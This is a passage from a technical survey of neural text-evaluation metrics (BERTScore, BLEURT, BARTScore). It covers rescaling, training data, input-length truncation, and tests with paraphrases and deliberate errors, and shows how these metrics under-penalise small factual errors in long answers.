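An unrelated pair now scores about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. Each encoder, layer and language has separate baselines for precision, recall and F1. In an example from the software's documentation, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, rescaling changes an F1 of 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, the scores of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 in the starch example become 0.47, 0.53 and 0.59.

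Rescaling can't change the order of two answers. The difference between their rescaled scores is

$$\hat{X}_1 - \hat{X}_2 = \frac{X_1 - X_2}{1 - b}$$

and $1 - b$ is positive, so the higher raw score is still the higher one. Correlations with human ratings also stay the same. Rescaling makes "starch dissolves" look further from "starch realigns", but it adds no information about which is true.

### Reading a difference of 0.01

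With a baseline of 0.83, a raw difference of 0.01 becomes about 0.06 after rescaling, so it is larger than it looks. Average scores over a whole test set can differ by about this much when one system is clearly better. Zhang and colleagues compared a transformer with an older translation system on a standard English-to-German test. The transformer was ahead by 3.2 BLEU points, a large gap in translation, and by 0.018 in raw BERTScore recall.

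The same difference can also be noise. *MedMeta* (2026) had language models write conclusions from medical studies, once with the correct evidence and once with negated evidence, and computed BERTScore against the published conclusions. Across six model configurations, average scores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with correct evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with negated evidence. Conclusions written from negated evidence scored higher in four of the six. The standard errors were 0.010 to 0.013, so a difference of 0.01 could not be distinguished from noise. Rescaling would not have helped, because it multiplies the differences and the standard errors by the same factor.

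A gap of 0.01 between two systems is therefore worth reporting only with its standard error and the name of the encoder. Between two individual answers, a gap that small is very weak evidence of which is correct. The published baselines come from single sentences, so they are also a poor guide to the lowest score a long answer can get. Shuffling the answers among the questions, as Krishnappa and colleagues did for BLEU and ROUGE, gives a better estimate.

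### What the original tests showed

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore in 2019 on translations, image captions and pairs of questions. This table gives some of their results with RoBERTa-large and no idf weighting.

| Test | Measure | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore F1 | BERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English sentences | Kendall | 0.42 | not reported | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Captioning systems | Pearson | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
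| Ordinary question pairs | AUC | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Question pairs with swapped words | AUC | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The translations came from the 2018 WMT competition and covered 14 language directions. In all 14, BERTScore's F1 agreed with human ratings of individual sentences better than BLEU did. Its Kendall correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.73, and BLEU's from 0.15 to 0.62. Leaving ties aside, this means BERTScore ranked roughly 63% to 86% of translation pairs in the same order as human raters, compared with roughly 57% to 81% for BLEU. BERTScore also beat RUSE, a metric trained on human ratings, on individual sentences.

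BERTScore's advantage was smaller for whole systems because BLEU's correlations were already close to the maximum. In six of the seven directions into English, system-level Pearson correlations were about 0.99 for BERTScore and 0.97 to 0.99 for BLEU. Turkish to English was the exception, at 0.50 for BERTScore and 0.66 for BLEU, but only five systems took part. When the researchers built 10,000 artificial systems by mixing the outputs of the real ones, BERTScore scored 0.76 and BLEU 0.59.

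For captions, the choice between precision, recall and F1 mattered more than the choice of metric. The test compared twelve captioning systems by how often people judged their captions at least as good as human ones. Recall correlated at 0.89 with these judgements, F1 at 0.32 and precision at −0.11. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people cared most about whether a caption mentioned the main objects in the picture, which recall measures. In another test, on shortened texts, recall agreed best with ratings of meaning and precision with ratings of grammar. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 as the most reliable choice for translation, but that doesn't show it is best for long answers.

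The question pairs tested whether a metric scores paraphrases higher than non-paraphrases. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so 0.5 is chance. The harder set contains pairs like "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which share all their words but differ in meaning. BLEU and ROUGE-L fell almost to chance on this set. BERTScore fell only from 0.76 to 0.69, but that still means it gave the non-paraphrase the higher score in nearly a third of comparisons.

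These were good results for 2019, and they support using BERTScore instead of BLEU to compare short texts.

### The choice of encoder and layer

A BERTScore depends heavily on the encoder. In the caption test, recall had a correlation with human judgement of 0.89 with RoBERTa-large embeddings and 0.18 with XLNet-large embeddings. Both are large general-purpose language models, and the formula was the same.

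Further training of the encoder can help or hurt. RoBERTa-large's AUC on the swapped-word pairs rose from 0.69 to 0.77 after additional training on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A version of BERT with additional training on paraphrases scored 0.61 on the same test, below ordinary BERT's 0.65. Zhang and colleagues advise users to consider their domain when choosing an encoder, and some later work uses encoders trained on scientific or medical text.

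Every layer of an encoder produces its own embeddings, so the user also has to choose a layer. Agreement with human ratings was usually best in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. The recommended layer is the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large and the 7th of 24 for XLNet-large. Zhang and colleagues picked most of these layers by how well they agreed with human ratings of translations from 2016. Although BERTScore is not trained on ratings, this choice tunes its default settings to translation, and a different layer might suit long answers better.

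Scores from different encoders or layers are not comparable, partly because their vectors occupy cones of different widths. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found that the embeddings of random words were much more similar to one another in XLNet and GPT-2 than in BERT. The BERTScore software prints a line listing the encoder, layer, weighting and version, much like SacreBLEU's line of settings. A paper that reports BERTScore should include this line.

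### What token matching leaves out

The formulas for precision and recall don't include token positions, so word order affects the score only through the embeddings, which reflect each token's context. "Starch recrystallises because bread goes stale" reverses the cause and effect in "Bread goes stale because starch recrystallises", but the words are the same, so every token has a match. Zhang and colleagues argue that contextual embeddings capture such differences, but the result on swapped words suggests that they do so only partly. The problem should be greater in long answers, where an explanation can depend on the order of whole sentences. Oliva and colleagues list the loss of relationships between sentences among the reported weaknesses of embedding metrics.

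Omissions also lower BERTScore only slightly. When a passage is removed from an answer, each reference token it matched is matched to the most similar token that remains, so its similarity doesn't drop to zero. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.93, and a deletion lowers the best similarity to 0.84 for half of the reference's tokens. Recall falls to 0.885 and F1 only to 0.91. *Sci2Pol* (2025) reports that the score of a machine-written policy brief hardly changed after large sections were removed. Similarly, *Computational Analysis of Semantic Connections Between Herman Melville Reading and Writing* (2026) found that short, generic sentences had high precision because they matched many different contexts in the reference text.

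BERTScore also doesn't measure how much a claim matters. Suppose an answer repeats a 300-token reference exactly, except that it replaces "recrystallises" with "dissolves" at a similarity of 0.88. Ignoring any effect on the other embeddings, recall falls by 0.12/300, or 0.0004. An answer that replaces 30 tokens with good synonyms, each at a similarity of 0.95, loses 0.005, more than ten times as much. The false answer therefore scores higher, as it did with ROUGE. This is consistent with *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021), which found that the metric is less sensitive to small errors when the candidate's wording is close to the reference.

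In medicine, one wrong term can make a sentence dangerous. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) asked language models to correct errors in clinical notes and graded the corrections with a combination of ROUGE-1, BLEURT and BERTScore. In one note, the only error is a diagnosis of aortic stenosis instead of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. A model that returned the sentence unchanged would match every word of the reference except the diagnosis.

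## Scoring with the trained models BLEURT and BARTScore

BERTScore combines word similarities by a fixed rule, so it can't learn that a wrong diagnosis matters more than a loose synonym. BLEURT and BARTScore give a trained model a larger role. BLEURT learns from human ratings, while BARTScore uses the probability a model assigns to a text.

### BLEURT: predicting a human rating

BLEURT joins the reference and the candidate into one input and passes it through BERT. BERTScore encodes the two texts separately and compares them afterwards. In BLEURT, BERT's layers can relate "dissolves" in one text to "recrystallises" in the other while they compute the embeddings. A marker at the start of the input has its own embedding $v$, which can draw on every token in both texts. The predicted rating is

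$$\hat{y} = Wv + b$$

where $W$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Given $N$ pairs of texts with human ratings $y_i$, training adjusts $W$, $b$ and BERT itself to reduce the average squared error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

Because human ratings are scarce, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT in three stages. The first is BERT's ordinary training to predict hidden words, which gives the model general knowledge of English but doesn't involve comparing a candidate with a reference.

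Sellam and colleagues next trained BLEURT on about 6.5 million pairs, which they made by automatically altering 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They hid some words and had BERT fill the gaps, which gives fluent text with changed content. They also translated passages into another language and back, which gives paraphrases and some realistic errors. They then deleted random words from about 30% of the results to imitate systems that cut their output short.

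Nobody rated these pairs. The model instead learned to predict several automatic signals for each one.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore | Shared words and similar embeddings |
| Back-translation likelihood | How probable each text is as a round-trip translation of the other, via French or German |
| Entailment | Whether one text implies the other, contradicts it or does neither |
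| Back-translation flag | Whether translation or gap-filling produced the change |

Gap-filling could easily turn the reference about bread into Candidate A, with "dissolves" in place of "recrystallises". BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore would be high for that pair. Only the entailment signal directly targets contradictions. It comes from another BERT model, trained on MNLI, and BLEURT can learn that model's mistakes. When Sellam and colleagues trained on one type of signal at a time, BERTScore, entailment and back-translation likelihood improved agreement with human ratings of translations, while BLEU and ROUGE reduced it. The researchers kept BLEU and ROUGE in case those scores agreed with human ratings on a future task.

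The last stage ties the score to human judgement by training the model, through regression, on human ratings from the WMT translation contests, using news text translated into English. The table gives the score's average Kendall correlations with human ratings of individual sentences. For each contest, the training ratings came from earlier years.

| Contest | Ratings for training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT without the Wikipedia stage | BLEURT |
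|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,360 | 0.324 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.625 |
| 2018 | 9,492 | 0.228 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.356 |
| 2019 | 147,691 | 0.227 | 0.320 | 0.332 | 0.338 |

The Wikipedia stage added 0.027 in 2017 and 0.006 in 2019, when there were far more ratings to learn from. This stage matters most when ratings are few or unlike the test data, a case that Sellam and colleagues also tested. BLEURT's lead over BERTScore was also modest by 2019, at 0.018 in Kendall correlation, or about one more correctly ordered pair in every hundred. On that year's official measure, which leaves out pairs with similar human ratings, the two metrics tied at 0.336.

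The raters' task matters just as much for long answers. According to Google Research, which maintains the software, most of them rated how far a translation "adequately expresses the meaning of the reference". Candidate C doesn't express that meaning at all, because it gives a different cause. A model that learned this task perfectly would give it a low score, which would be right for a translation but wrong for an answer. Google Research also warns that the ratings correlate strongly with fluency, so BLEURT partly measures how well a text reads. That part of the score is less useful now that language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

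### BLEURT-20 and the other versions

Since October 2021, Google Research has recommended BLEURT-20. This version grew out of *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which replaced BERT with RemBERT, a 32-layer model trained on 104 languages. The software's page *BLEURT Checkpoints* lists BLEURT-20's training data as about 430,000 rated pairs from the contests of 2015 to 2019 and 160,000 artificial pairs, in which the candidate is either an exact copy of the reference or random tokens. The page describes the Wikipedia stage only for the older English models.

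The artificial pairs help fix BLEURT-20's scale, on which a score of about 0 means a random output and about 1 a perfect one, though some scores fall slightly outside this range. A fluent, on-topic answer that is false fits neither end, so it isn't obvious what score Candidate A should get.

For English, the newer RemBERT version of BLEURT is only slightly more accurate than the original. On translations into English from the 2020 contest, Pu and colleagues measured agreement of 0.225 for the RemBERT version and 0.212 for the original, using a variant of Kendall correlation. At system level, the original was marginally ahead, at 0.762 against 0.757. The larger benefit of the RemBERT version is that it covers other languages. It is slow without a graphics processor (GPU), taking about 80 minutes to score 1,000 pairs, compared with about four minutes with one.

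A "BLEURT score" can come from any of these models, and scores from different models are not comparable. Google's software uses a tiny test model by default, which Google Research advises against using because it is so inaccurate. The wrapper from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, defaults to an older mid-sized model. If a paper reports BLEURT scores without naming the model, readers can't tell whether they came from a good model or the test model.

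### BARTScore: the probability of a text

Besides an encoder, BART has a decoder, which generates an output text one token at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token that could come next. BARTScore uses these probabilities without generating anything new. It gives the model a text $x$ and adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in an existing text $y$:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

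Here $m$ is the number of tokens in $y$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The weights $\omega_t$ could emphasise rare words, as in BERTScore. Yuan and colleagues tried this and several other schemes, but none did better than equal weights. Their released code, *bart_score.py*, divides the sum by the number of tokens, so every $\omega_t$ is $1/m$.

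Suppose $x$ is the reference about bread and $y$ is the candidate "starch molecules realign". The model assigns its three tokens, one per word, invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which add up to −4.61 and average −1.54. A score closer to zero is better. Raising $e$ to the power of the average gives 0.22, the geometric mean of the three probabilities.

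Now compare it with a longer, false candidate.

| Candidate | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| starch molecules realign | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | −4.61 | −1.54 |
| starch molecules dissolve in water | 0.5, 0.2, 0.04, 0.6, 0.5 | −6.73 | −1.35 |

The model correctly assigns "dissolve" a lower probability than "realign". The false candidate still gets the better average because "in" and "water" are easy to predict after "dissolve". Without dividing by the number of tokens, the true candidate would score higher, but every additional token would lower the score, giving the shortest answer an unfair advantage. Averaging removes that penalty but favors predictable wording, so stock phrases and repetition can raise the score of a long answer.

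Averaging also dilutes errors, much as it does in BERTScore. If a wrong word has a probability of 0.001 where the right word would have had 0.1, the sum of the log probabilities drops by 4.6. The average drops by 1.5 in a three-token candidate and by 0.015 in a 300-token answer.

### Which text predicts which

The formula doesn't specify which texts $x$ and $y$ are. Yuan and colleagues define four variants, one of which doesn't use a reference.

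| Variant | Text given to the model | Text scored | Uses a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to candidate ("faithfulness") | Source document | Candidate | No |
| Reference to candidate ("precision") | Reference | Candidate | Yes |
| Candidate to reference ("recall") | Candidate | Reference | Yes |
| Mean of the last two ("F score") | Each in turn | Each in turn | Yes |

Scoring from reference to candidate penalises anything the reference doesn't make likely, so adding Candidate C's correct second cause to an answer would probably lower the score. Scoring from candidate to reference measures how well the answer predicts the reference, so extra material lowers the score less. This direction also removes the length effect in the starch example when comparing answers to the same question, because the scored text is always the same reference. The fourth variant is a plain average of the two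 directions, unlike ROUGE's F-score.

The evidence for BARTScore differs between its variants, so anyone reporting a score needs to name the variant. Yuan and colleagues chose a variant for each test according to what the human raters had judged. Some of their most striking results come from 60 news articles, each summarised by seven methods, where plain BARTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with ratings of coherence, compared with 0.15 for BERTScore. That test used the source-to-candidate variant, which scores a summary against the article. Their one summarisation test of the candidate-to-reference variant used human counts of how much of a reference's content each summary covered. BARTScore's correlation there was 0.44, or 0.49 in its best version, compared with 0.50 for ROUGE-1. Anyone who cites the coherence result to justify grading answers against references is therefore relying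 on a test of a different procedure.

Question answering complicates the choice because there may be no source document. The question is a poor substitute because it doesn't contain the facts. If a system retrieves documents before answering, those can serve as the source, but the score then depends on whether the documents are right.

In *bart_score.py*, the order in which the user passes the two texts sets the scoring direction, and swapping them by mistake still produces a normal-looking number. The function for several references averages the scores by default, so an answer that matches one of three references perfectly loses credit for differing from the other two. BERTScore takes the best score instead. LM-Polygraph's implementation, *Source code for lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.bart_score*, offers a single variant labelled "rh", presumably for reference to hypothesis ("hypothesis"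 is Yuan and colleagues' word for the candidate).

### What fine-tuning BART adds

BART was originally trained to restore damaged text, which isn't quite the same as summarising or paraphrasing. Yuan and colleagues therefore also used versions that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. One was fine-tuned to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They then spent less than an hour training this version further on 30,000 examples from ParaBank2, a collection of paraphrases.

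| Model | Translation (Kendall) | Data-to-text (Spearman) | Telling correct from incorrect summary sentences (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BART | 0.281 | 0.190 | 0.684 |
| With news summaries | 0.317 | 0.228 | 0.836 |
| With news summaries and paraphrases | 0.331 | 0.242 | 0.788 |
| BERTScore, for comparison | 0.317 | 0.193 | 0.713 |

The translation and data-to-text tests averaged the scores from reference to candidate and from candidate to reference. Plain BARTScore did worse than BERTScore on translation and beat it only after both rounds of fine-tuning. BLEURT, which needs human ratings, scored 0.325 on the same translations. The tests in the last column used the source instead of a reference, and training on paraphrases made those results worse. Yuan and colleagues find this reasonable because a summary isn't a paraphrase of its article.

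A long answer and its reference are rarely paraphrases of each other, and neither is a summary of the other, so models trained on paraphrases or summaries don't suit them very well. The default model in *bart_score.py* was trained on news summaries, and users have to load the paraphrase version separately.

BARTScore also responds to small changes in the input. Adding the words "such as" raised the correlation for German-to-English translation from 0.205 to 0.238, a larger gain than paraphrase training gave. Yuan and colleagues had found this phrase by searching on the previous year's translations. Such prompts usually helped when people rated shared content, but only a few helped when they rated factual correctness. BARTScore was worse at ranking summarisers that copy sentences than those that write their own, which could matter for systems that quote their sources at length.

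### When the answer doesn't fit

BLEU and ROUGE can score texts of any length, but neural metrics have a maximum input length, and the software cuts off any text beyond it. The table converts tokens to words at the usual rough rate of three words to four tokens.

| Released metric | Maximum tokens | Applies to | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore with RoBERTa-large | 510 | Each text | 380 |
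| BLEURT, Hugging Face default | 125 | Both texts together | 95 |
| BLEURT-20 | 512 | Both texts together | 380 |
| BARTScore, *bart_score.py* | 1,024 | Each text | 770 |

By default, BLEURT accepts 128 tokens, three of which are markers. An average ELI5 reference has 130 words, or about 170 tokens, so the reference alone is too long. If the reference and the answer shared the space equally, BLEURT would compare a little over two sentences of each. BLEURT-20 can take an average ELI5 reference together with an answer of about 250 words, but many language models write longer answers. LM-Polygraph's version of BARTScore has a default limit of 256 tokens, a quarter of the original's.

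Text beyond the token limit can't affect the score. Two answers that are identical up to the limit get the same BERTScore, even if one of them ends with a dangerous recommendation. If the software truncates the reference, a candidate gets no credit for covering the missing part. The resulting score looks like any other, so the only way to notice truncation is to count the tokens beforehand and report how many texts exceeded the limit.

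Truncation can also shift a metric's whole scale. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) applied xCOMET-XXL, a translation metric trained on ratings and limited to 512 tokens, to whole documents. Scores averaged about 0.16, whereas the metric typically gives single sentences or short paragraphs 0.5 to 0.9. MetricX-24, which has a limit of 1,536 tokens, was less affected. The study did not test BLEURT or BARTScore, but BLEURT-20 has the same limit as xCOMET-XXL and, like it, has to fit several texts within that limit.

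Splitting long texts into sentences and averaging the scores avoids truncation in translation, where each output sentence usually corresponds to one in the reference. But two explanations of why bread goes stale may have different numbers of sentences and make their points in a different order, so someone must first decide which sentences to compare. BLEURT's command-line tool can also split answers by accident. It treats each line of a plain text file as a separate text, so an answer with paragraph breaks becomes several candidates, and the answers after it are paired with the wrong references.

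### Models that learned from single sentences

Even an answer that fits within the model's input limit may be unlike anything in the training data. The human ratings used to train BLEURT are of translated sentences, so they don't train it to penalise an answer that contradicts itself three sentences later, or to reward one that explains things in a helpful order. BARTScore's training data is somewhat broader, because the news-summary version was trained on whole articles and summaries of several sentences.

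Yuan and colleagues divided translations into four groups by reference length and found that BARTScore's agreement with people varied less between groups than that of other metrics. They describe this as robustness to input length. However, the longest group ended at 54 tokens, less than a third of an average ELI5 reference, and had too few examples to include for three of the seven language pairs, so the result doesn't cover answers of several paragraphs.

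There is evidence that training metrics on sentences does less damage than one might expect. In *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level*, Deutsch, Juraska and colleagues (2023) built paragraph-length data from existing sentence-level data and trained metrics on it. Metrics designed for single sentences scored whole paragraphs just as well as the metrics trained on paragraphs. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because of the nature of reference-based evaluation and partly because their datasets may not capture everything that happens in a paragraph. If people judged each sentence separately, a metric can match their judgements perfectly without measuring how the sentences fit together.

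The study by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation. They took English documents with Korean translations from nine systems and made mixed versions by combining segments from different systems. Korean verbs mark the level of politeness, so a mixed document can move from a plain style to a formal polite one and then to an informal polite one within three sentences. When readers were asked which of two passages came from a single translator, they picked the coherent one in 87% of trials. Yet all 14 metrics in the study gave coherent and mixed documents nearly the same scores.

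This is unsurprising for six of the metrics, which score each segment separately and so can't detect a mismatch. The other eight used context or whole documents and also failed. One of them was based on a large language model that could fit the full text, so a longer input limit isn't enough. Professional translators who could see the full text but rated it segment by segment also gave both versions equivalent scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rating procedure gives raters no place to record a judgement about the whole document, and that metrics trained on such ratings are unlikely to learn to make one.

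Their experiment covers one language pair and one kind of flaw, inconsistent style and terminology. The mixed documents kept the original content in its original order, so the experiment doesn't show whether the metrics would detect a missing step in an argument. In long answers, flaws of that kind are more serious than inconsistent style or terminology. The ratings used to train BLEURT were also given one sentence at a time, so there is little reason to expect it to detect such flaws.

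## Testing metrics with paraphrases and deliberate errors

Anyone with a few good answers can test a metric without collecting human ratings. The tester takes a good answer $a$ and makes two versions of it. The paraphrase $a^{+}$ keeps the meaning and changes the words, and the corrupted version $a^{-}$ keeps nearly all the words and breaks the meaning. With $S(r, a)$ for the metric's score against the reference $r$, there are two things to check:

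$$\text{Detection: } S(r,a) > S(r,a^{-}) \qquad\qquad \text{Preference: } S(r,a^{+}) > S(r,a^{-})$$

The detection test only checks that the error lowers the score. The much harder preference test checks that the error lowers the score more than harmless rewording does. A metric that gives the original 0.93, the paraphrase 0.90 and the corrupted version 0.92 passes the detection test and fails the preference test.

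*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) shows why metrics should be tested with paraphrases as well as deliberate errors. MAUVE, a metric that compares whole collections of texts, shifted by 27.6 with GPT-2 embeddings when the researchers inserted contradictions. Harmless paraphrasing shifted it by 27.3, so the first shift alone doesn't show that MAUVE detected the contradictions.

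The good answer shouldn't be a copy of the reference. Any change to a copy tends to lower the score, so the metric would pass the error-detection test almost automatically.

These changes suit long answers. A serious error should lower the score by more than any of the harmless changes does.

| Change | Example | The score should |
|---|---|---|
| Reword throughout | Candidate B in place of the reference | Stay about the same |
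| Swap one word for a synonym | "recrystallises" becomes "retrogrades", the technical term | Stay about the same |
| Reorder independent points | Moisture first, then starch | Stay about the same |
| Change the style | Encyclopaedia prose becomes plain talk | Stay about the same |
| Add correct, relevant detail | Explain why crystals make the crumb firm | Stay the same or rise |
| Negate the main claim | "Starch does not recrystallise" | Fall sharply |
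| Reverse cause and effect | "Starch recrystallises because bread goes stale" | Fall sharply |
| Change a name | "starch" becomes "gluten" | Fall sharply |
| Change a number | Bread stales fastest at 40 °C instead of 4 °C | Fall sharply |
| Remove a necessary step or the ending | Leave out what happens to the starch | Fall |
| Shuffle steps that depend on each other | The result comes before its cause | Fall |
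| Repeat the last phrase | "as it ages as it ages as it ages" | Fall |

A full paraphrase changes far more words than a one-word error does, so the table also includes a one-word synonym. If the synonym "retrogrades" scores no higher than the error "dissolves", the size of the edit can't be the reason. The table has rows on style and added detail because Xian and colleagues found that the style and length of long answers can both bias automatic scores.

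Someone has to read the edited answers before scoring them, because the edits can go wrong. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) gives "the cake she did not baked" as an example of negating a random word, but a metric might score that phrase lower only because of its grammar. Language models can also fail to introduce the intended error. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), clinicians reviewed errors that a model was supposed to have put into radiology reports. One report was identical to the original, and in another, the model's "negation" only changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with".

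Metrics can also be tested on answers with increasing numbers of errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took 100 answers of 250 to 700 characters and had a language model write five versions of each: a faithful paraphrase and four versions with more and more factual errors. A good metric's scores should fall at every step. They tested LLM judges and systems that check individual claims, not any of the five metrics, but the same design would work for those. They also describe an earlier benchmark, GO FIGURE (2021), in which ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

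### Single errors in single sentences

The largest test of whether these metrics detect deliberate changes comes from machine translation. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) has 31,000 examples, built from sentences in ten languages that Google Translate had put into English. The researchers corrected serious mistakes in the translations, then introduced one change at a time, of 35 kinds in all, and checked the results by hand. A metric's accuracy is the percentage of examples in which it scores the translation higher without the change than with it, so a tie counts as a failure.

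| Change | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BLEURT-20 | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 65.4 | 57.7 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 96.9 |
| Negation | 91.3 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Wrong name | 90.5 | 87.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Wrong number | 89.0 | 82.5 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| Word replaced by one that is too general | 69.5 | 63.3 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| Phrase left out | 79.2 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.2 |
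| Last word doubled | 93.2 | 99.7 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Average over all changes | 78.7 | 66.6 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 88.2 |

Ties probably explain much of the trouble that BLEU and ROUGE-2 have with opposites. If a translation has "pain" where the reference has "ache", replacing "pain" with "pleasure" leaves both scores unchanged, because neither word matches. A negation, by contrast, usually adds a word, which breaks up n-grams that matched.

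BERTScore and BLEURT-20 missed few errors of any kind. They did less well when the error replaced a word with one that was too general, such as "activities" for religious "ceremonies". This is worrying for long answers, because a vague explanation can be mistaken for a good one. BARTScore failed more than a fifth of the time when the only change was a repeated last word, which is consistent with its tendency to reward predictable wording.

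An accuracy of 98% says nothing about how far the score fell. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also divided each drop by the drop for an empty translation $\varnothing$:

$$z = \frac{S(r,a) - S(r,a^{-})}{S(r,a) - S(r,\varnothing)}$$

For BERTScore, $z$ averaged 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case. The change to lower case doesn't affect the meaning, but it lowered the score more than seven times as much as a wrong number did.

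BLEURT-20 separates good translations from ones with errors more clearly than BERTScore, BARTScore or BLEU does. Karpinska and colleagues report Welch's t, the average drop in score divided by its standard error. For negation, t was 41.5 for BLEURT-20, 15.6 for BERTScore, 9.4 for BARTScore and 7.3 for BLEU. For wrong numbers, it was 9.2 for BLEURT-20, 7.2 for BARTScore, 4.4 for BLEU and only 2.1 for BERTScore, even though BERTScore scored the good translation higher in 98.9% of pairs.

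These results have two limitations for grading long answers. The sentences were only 15 to 25 words long. DEMETR also has no paraphrases to compare with the errors, so a metric could score 98% on it and still fail the preference test every time.

### Cutting, repeating and reordering longer texts

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether metrics detect deliberate errors in longer texts, including three-sentence news summaries and translated talks of about seven sentences. They used one human-written text as the candidate and others as references, then damaged the candidate by increasing amounts. A metric passed if its average score kept falling as the damage grew.

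The metrics passed most of these tests, but several failed when the researchers cut off the end of the text. BERTScore's F1 for summaries didn't fall, because precision rose as recall dropped. He et al. suspect this happens because different summaries of an article are most alike at the beginning, so the remaining text matches the reference better than the missing text did. ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and three of BARTScore's four variants also failed. The fourth variant, which scores from candidate to reference, passed, as did BERTScore recall. The researchers recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1 or giving recall more weight.

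Every metric passed the same test on single translated sentences. He et al. think missing content was easier to detect there because the candidate and reference differed by only a few tokens. Two long answers to a question are rarely that similar, so the failures on summaries are a better guide to how the metrics will handle long answers.

Every variant of BARTScore failed to penalize repetition. In one test, the researchers added copies of each summary's last four words to its end. When the news-summary model scored from reference to candidate, the average score rose from −2.72 to −1.45 after thirty copies. BLEURT, which they tested only on translations, fell from 0.716 to 0.666 after ten copies but rose to 0.689 after thirty.

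Copying the source text can also raise recall. When He and colleagues submitted an entire news article as its own summary, BERTScore recall rose from 0.27 to 0.33, although F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.07. A question-answering system that pastes in the documents it retrieved might raise its recall in the same way, so it helps to check a high recall against the answer's length.

BLEU passed all of the study's translation tests, although it agrees with human ratings less well than the neural metrics do. The tests by He and colleagues compared average scores over a whole test set, which hides BLEU's misses on single sentences. Karpinska and colleagues counted individual sentences in DEMETR, so those misses lowered BLEU's result there to 78.7%. Passing the study's tests is therefore weak evidence that a metric is good, especially for grading one answer at a time.

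### Three kinds of blindness

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test harmless changes alongside harmful ones, which neither DEMETR nor the blind-spots study did. BERTScore looks considerably worse in this comparison. The results also help separate three problems that people often lump together as a failure to capture meaning.

**Failure to recognize paraphrases** mainly affects BLEU and ROUGE, as Candidate B showed. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) scored 20 pairs of software descriptions with the same meaning and 20 with different meanings. BLEU averaged 65 for the paraphrases and 56 for the other pairs, and ROUGE averaged 55 and 50. BERTScore with a small BERT model separated the two groups much better, with scores of 85 and 60. With RoBERTa-large, it gave the pairs with different meanings 81, which the paper treats as poor discrimination.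 But 81 may be a low score, because BERTScore with RoBERTa-large gives even unrelated sentences about 83.

BARTScore is also sensitive to rewording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that mild, meaning-preserving edits consistently lowered its scores for legal summaries. The study scored summaries against their source documents, so the effect may differ when BARTScore uses a reference instead.

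All five metrics **penalise small, decisive errors too little**, though BLEURT-20 has this problem least on DEMETR's sentences. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested metrics on spine MRI reports and found that paraphrasing lowered BERTScore by 6.6% and BLEU by 14.2%. Reversing a negation lowered standard metrics by 6.6%, and naming the wrong part of the spine lowered them by 5.3%. Reversing a finding thus lowered scores no more than rewording it. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found a similar trade-off in medical reports. BLEU and ROUGE-L penalised harmless changes of style, while BERTScore tolerated those changes but penalised harmful errors too little.

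Metrics can miss errors even when a text contains many of them. In *CTest-Metric* (2026), BERTScore fell by about 0.02 when CT reports contained multiple errors, while GREEN, a metric designed for radiology, fell by 0.61. The two scales aren't comparable, and 0.02 is a larger drop than it looks if the scores were raw, but BERTScore still changed least of all the metrics. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), a language model put a factual error into every sentence of long reference summaries by replacing a few words, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore hardly fell.

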